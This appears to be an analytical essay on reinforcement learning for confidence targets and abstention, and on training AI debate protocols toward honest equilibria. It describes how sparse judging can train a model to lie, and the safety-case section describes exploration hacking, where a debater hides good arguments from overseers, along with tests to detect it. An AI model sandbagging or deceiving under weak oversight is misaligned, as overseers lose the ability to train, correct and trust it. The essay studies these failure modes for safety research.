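Training one model to follow many targets is harder than training a separate model for each. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put the target in the prompt and applied the matching penalty for errors, but the model behaved almost the same at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm.

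The method used GRPO, as TruthRL does. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each an advantage, which determines how much more or less likely training makes that response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. With a penalty of 9, the average is −2.25 and the standard deviation is 3.90, so the advantage is still −1.73. In any group with just two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The size can affect the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that these were rare and became rarer during training. The differences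 between TruthRL's three abstention rewards must therefore have come from these mixed groups or from chance differences between training runs.

This is a serious problem for a judge who relies on rare checks and large penalties. Suppose a model plays the supplier with an unsafe, uncertified batch, and the judge checks 1% of claims. Any penalty L above 990 would make silence the best response. Now suppose four of the model's eight responses claim safety and four stay silent. If the judge catches no lies, each lie has an advantage of 1 and each silence has −1. If the judge catches one lie, even an enormous L gives that lie an advantage of only about −2.65, while the other seven responses, including three lies, get about 0.38 each. The judge catches a lie in only about 4% of such groups, so training makes lying more common however large L is.

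He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they multiplied all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. At b = 1, a correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. The scaling leaves the best response unchanged because it multiplies every payoff at a given target by the same positive number.

With these changes, a four-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and about 49% at a target of 90%. The share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division, the abstention curves for different targets nearly coincided again, and the same happened when they held b at 1 throughout. All these versions had the same best response, but training found a policy that responded to the target in only some of them. This is good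 evidence that training can fail even when the incentives are right. (Keeping b fixed made little difference to overall benchmark scores, so the schedule's advantage is less clear than the effect on abstention suggests.)

The improved method still depends on how well the model can estimate its own accuracy. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the larger 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its accuracy targets by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as a model trained only to answer correctly. Averaged across targets, the larger model scored −0.13 per question, whereas it would have scored 0 by never answering.

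A model can also learn the decisions without learning the rule behind them. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to imitate the right decisions at targets of 50% and 90%, along with examples in which it always answered. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a target of 50% but only 17% at the easier, untrained target of 30%. Training on four targets removed most of these reversals. But in both versions, asking for a reply of a few words raised the share it answered at a target of 75% to about 93%, from 1% in the first version and 5% in the second.

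### Correct answers and supported answers

All these rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, not on whether the model has evidence for it. *CalibraRL* (2026) also rewards correctness, even though it trains a model to answer from supplied documents or say it doesn't know. It grades answers against a list of acceptable ones, so a lucky guess that the documents don't support earns the full reward, and a faithful report of a mistaken document counts as an error. Our supplier has the opposite incentives, because the judge rewards a certificate even when it is wrong.

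A reward for support would therefore train a model to judge whether it can find a source the judge will accept, rather than whether its answer is correct. A model that is 95% sure of a fact but has only a 30% chance of finding such a source should answer if a 75% target applies to correctness, but abstain if it applies to support. Confidence-target experiments don't measure how well a model would learn to judge its chance of finding support.

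*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes somewhat closer by using a retrieval-augmented reward. But for short questions, it still gives 1 for a correct answer, 1 for expressing uncertainty and 0 for an error, so a model with any chance of being wrong does best by always abstaining. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions from PopQA, a factual benchmark, and 27.5% from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The paper's explanation is that the model can raise its reward with the least change in behaviour by keeping the answers it is confident about. This gap between the best response and the trained behaviour was useful, because a model that always abstains is worthless to users, but a designer can't be sure that longer training won't close it.

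### A debate that barely trained

In debate, a model trains against an opponent that is also learning. *When Debate Fails*, by Hannah Guan and Charles Hou, tests the protocol in which a prover splits a claim into parts and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, for each role. The debates were about multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages of several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was right, and an oracle made up of larger language models judged the final part by majority vote over several checks.

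The estimator's reward for giving probability p to a part was

−(y − p)²,

where y is 1 if the oracle judges the part true and 0 if it judges it false. If the oracle will judge the part true with probability q, the expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q. Reporting its real estimate is therefore the estimator's best response, whatever the prover does. An estimator that always says 0.5 loses 0.25 on every part.

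The prover earned rewards for finding parts where the estimator's probabilities were wrong and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct final answers. The paper describes this reward but gives no formula. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three full debates for each question. The researchers updated the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, using GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The theory recommends this kind of schedule, but it limited the prover to 20 updates.

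The estimator's errors varied widely from round to round and did not steadily shrink, although their range was slightly narrower than an untrained pair's. Its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Larger versions, with three and eight billion parameters, also showed no clear learning. The eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds.

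These measurements don't support the paper's claim that the debaters settled into bad strategies. The prover barely changed in training, so it can't have learned to exploit the estimator, and the paper itself compares it to a fixed prover that sometimes wins by chance. The paper reports no final-answer accuracy, so we can't tell whether the debates made the answers better or worse.

### Was the gap between equilibrium and training to blame?

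Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch, not merely to scale. They argue that the protocol's incentives don't suit gradient-based training, which adjusts a model in small steps towards higher reward. The estimator's results make this hard to accept. It was learning to predict labels under a rule that rewards honest probabilities whatever the opponent does, so its failure looks more like difficulty with the task than a problem of strategy. In one transcript, the three-billion-parameter estimator kept giving probabilities near 0.5 even though the passage was in its prompt, and the prover's parts had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

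The oracle may also have changed the prover's incentives. The paper describes the rewards as noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness. If false parts often pass the final check, honesty may no longer be the prover's best response. In that case, a prover that didn't learn to be honest wouldn't show that training had failed to find the best response.

The payoffs also differ from those in the theory, which are zero-sum with rising stakes. Training the estimator directly on the oracle's labels should have made its job easier, but this training replaced the contest the theorems describe. Rewarding the prover for correct final answers requires knowing those answers, which debate is meant to supply. The theorems require stable arguments, but many of the arguments here weren't even coherent.

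*When Debate Fails* therefore shows that a small implementation of the protocol did not learn, but leaves open whether training can reach the honest equilibrium. The experiments by He and colleagues isolate the gap between theory and training much better, because they change how training uses the rewards while keeping the best response fixed. A comparable debate experiment would need an estimator that can already judge ordinary claims and a prover that clearly changes during training. To work up to this, Guan and Hou suggest first checking the oracle, then training the estimator separately and holding it fixed while the prover learns.

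### What training would have to achieve

According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a developer would need to show, before relying on an honest equilibrium, that models of a realistic size can play it, that training has converged, and that it has converged close to a global equilibrium. The last condition means that neither debater could do much better on average with any other policy, even one very different from its current policy.

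Rewards that level off are evidence only that training has settled. The prover's reward in *When Debate Fails* also showed no lasting improvement, because the prover was hardly learning. Rewards would also level off for a model stuck in the abstention trap, even though it could earn more by answering the easier questions.

The main concern in the sketch is a deliberate version of this problem, called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Developers could also train another model to predict how much reward remains to be found.

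The safety case acknowledges that none of these tests yet provides the guarantee it needs. It also has no good evidence that gradient descent would avoid getting stuck at a poor local solution. Its main evidence that training could find the equilibrium is that computers can efficiently solve similar leader-and-follower games when every strategy can be listed in a table. Nobody can list all of a language model's strategies this way.

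Even a successfully trained model could behave badly later, because it may get different questions or may have learned to behave well only during training. The sketch therefore proposes continuing the debates and retraining for as long as the model is in use. This could keep the average error rate low, but it can't prevent the first mistake of a new kind, so the argument covers only uses in which a few mistakes would do little harm.
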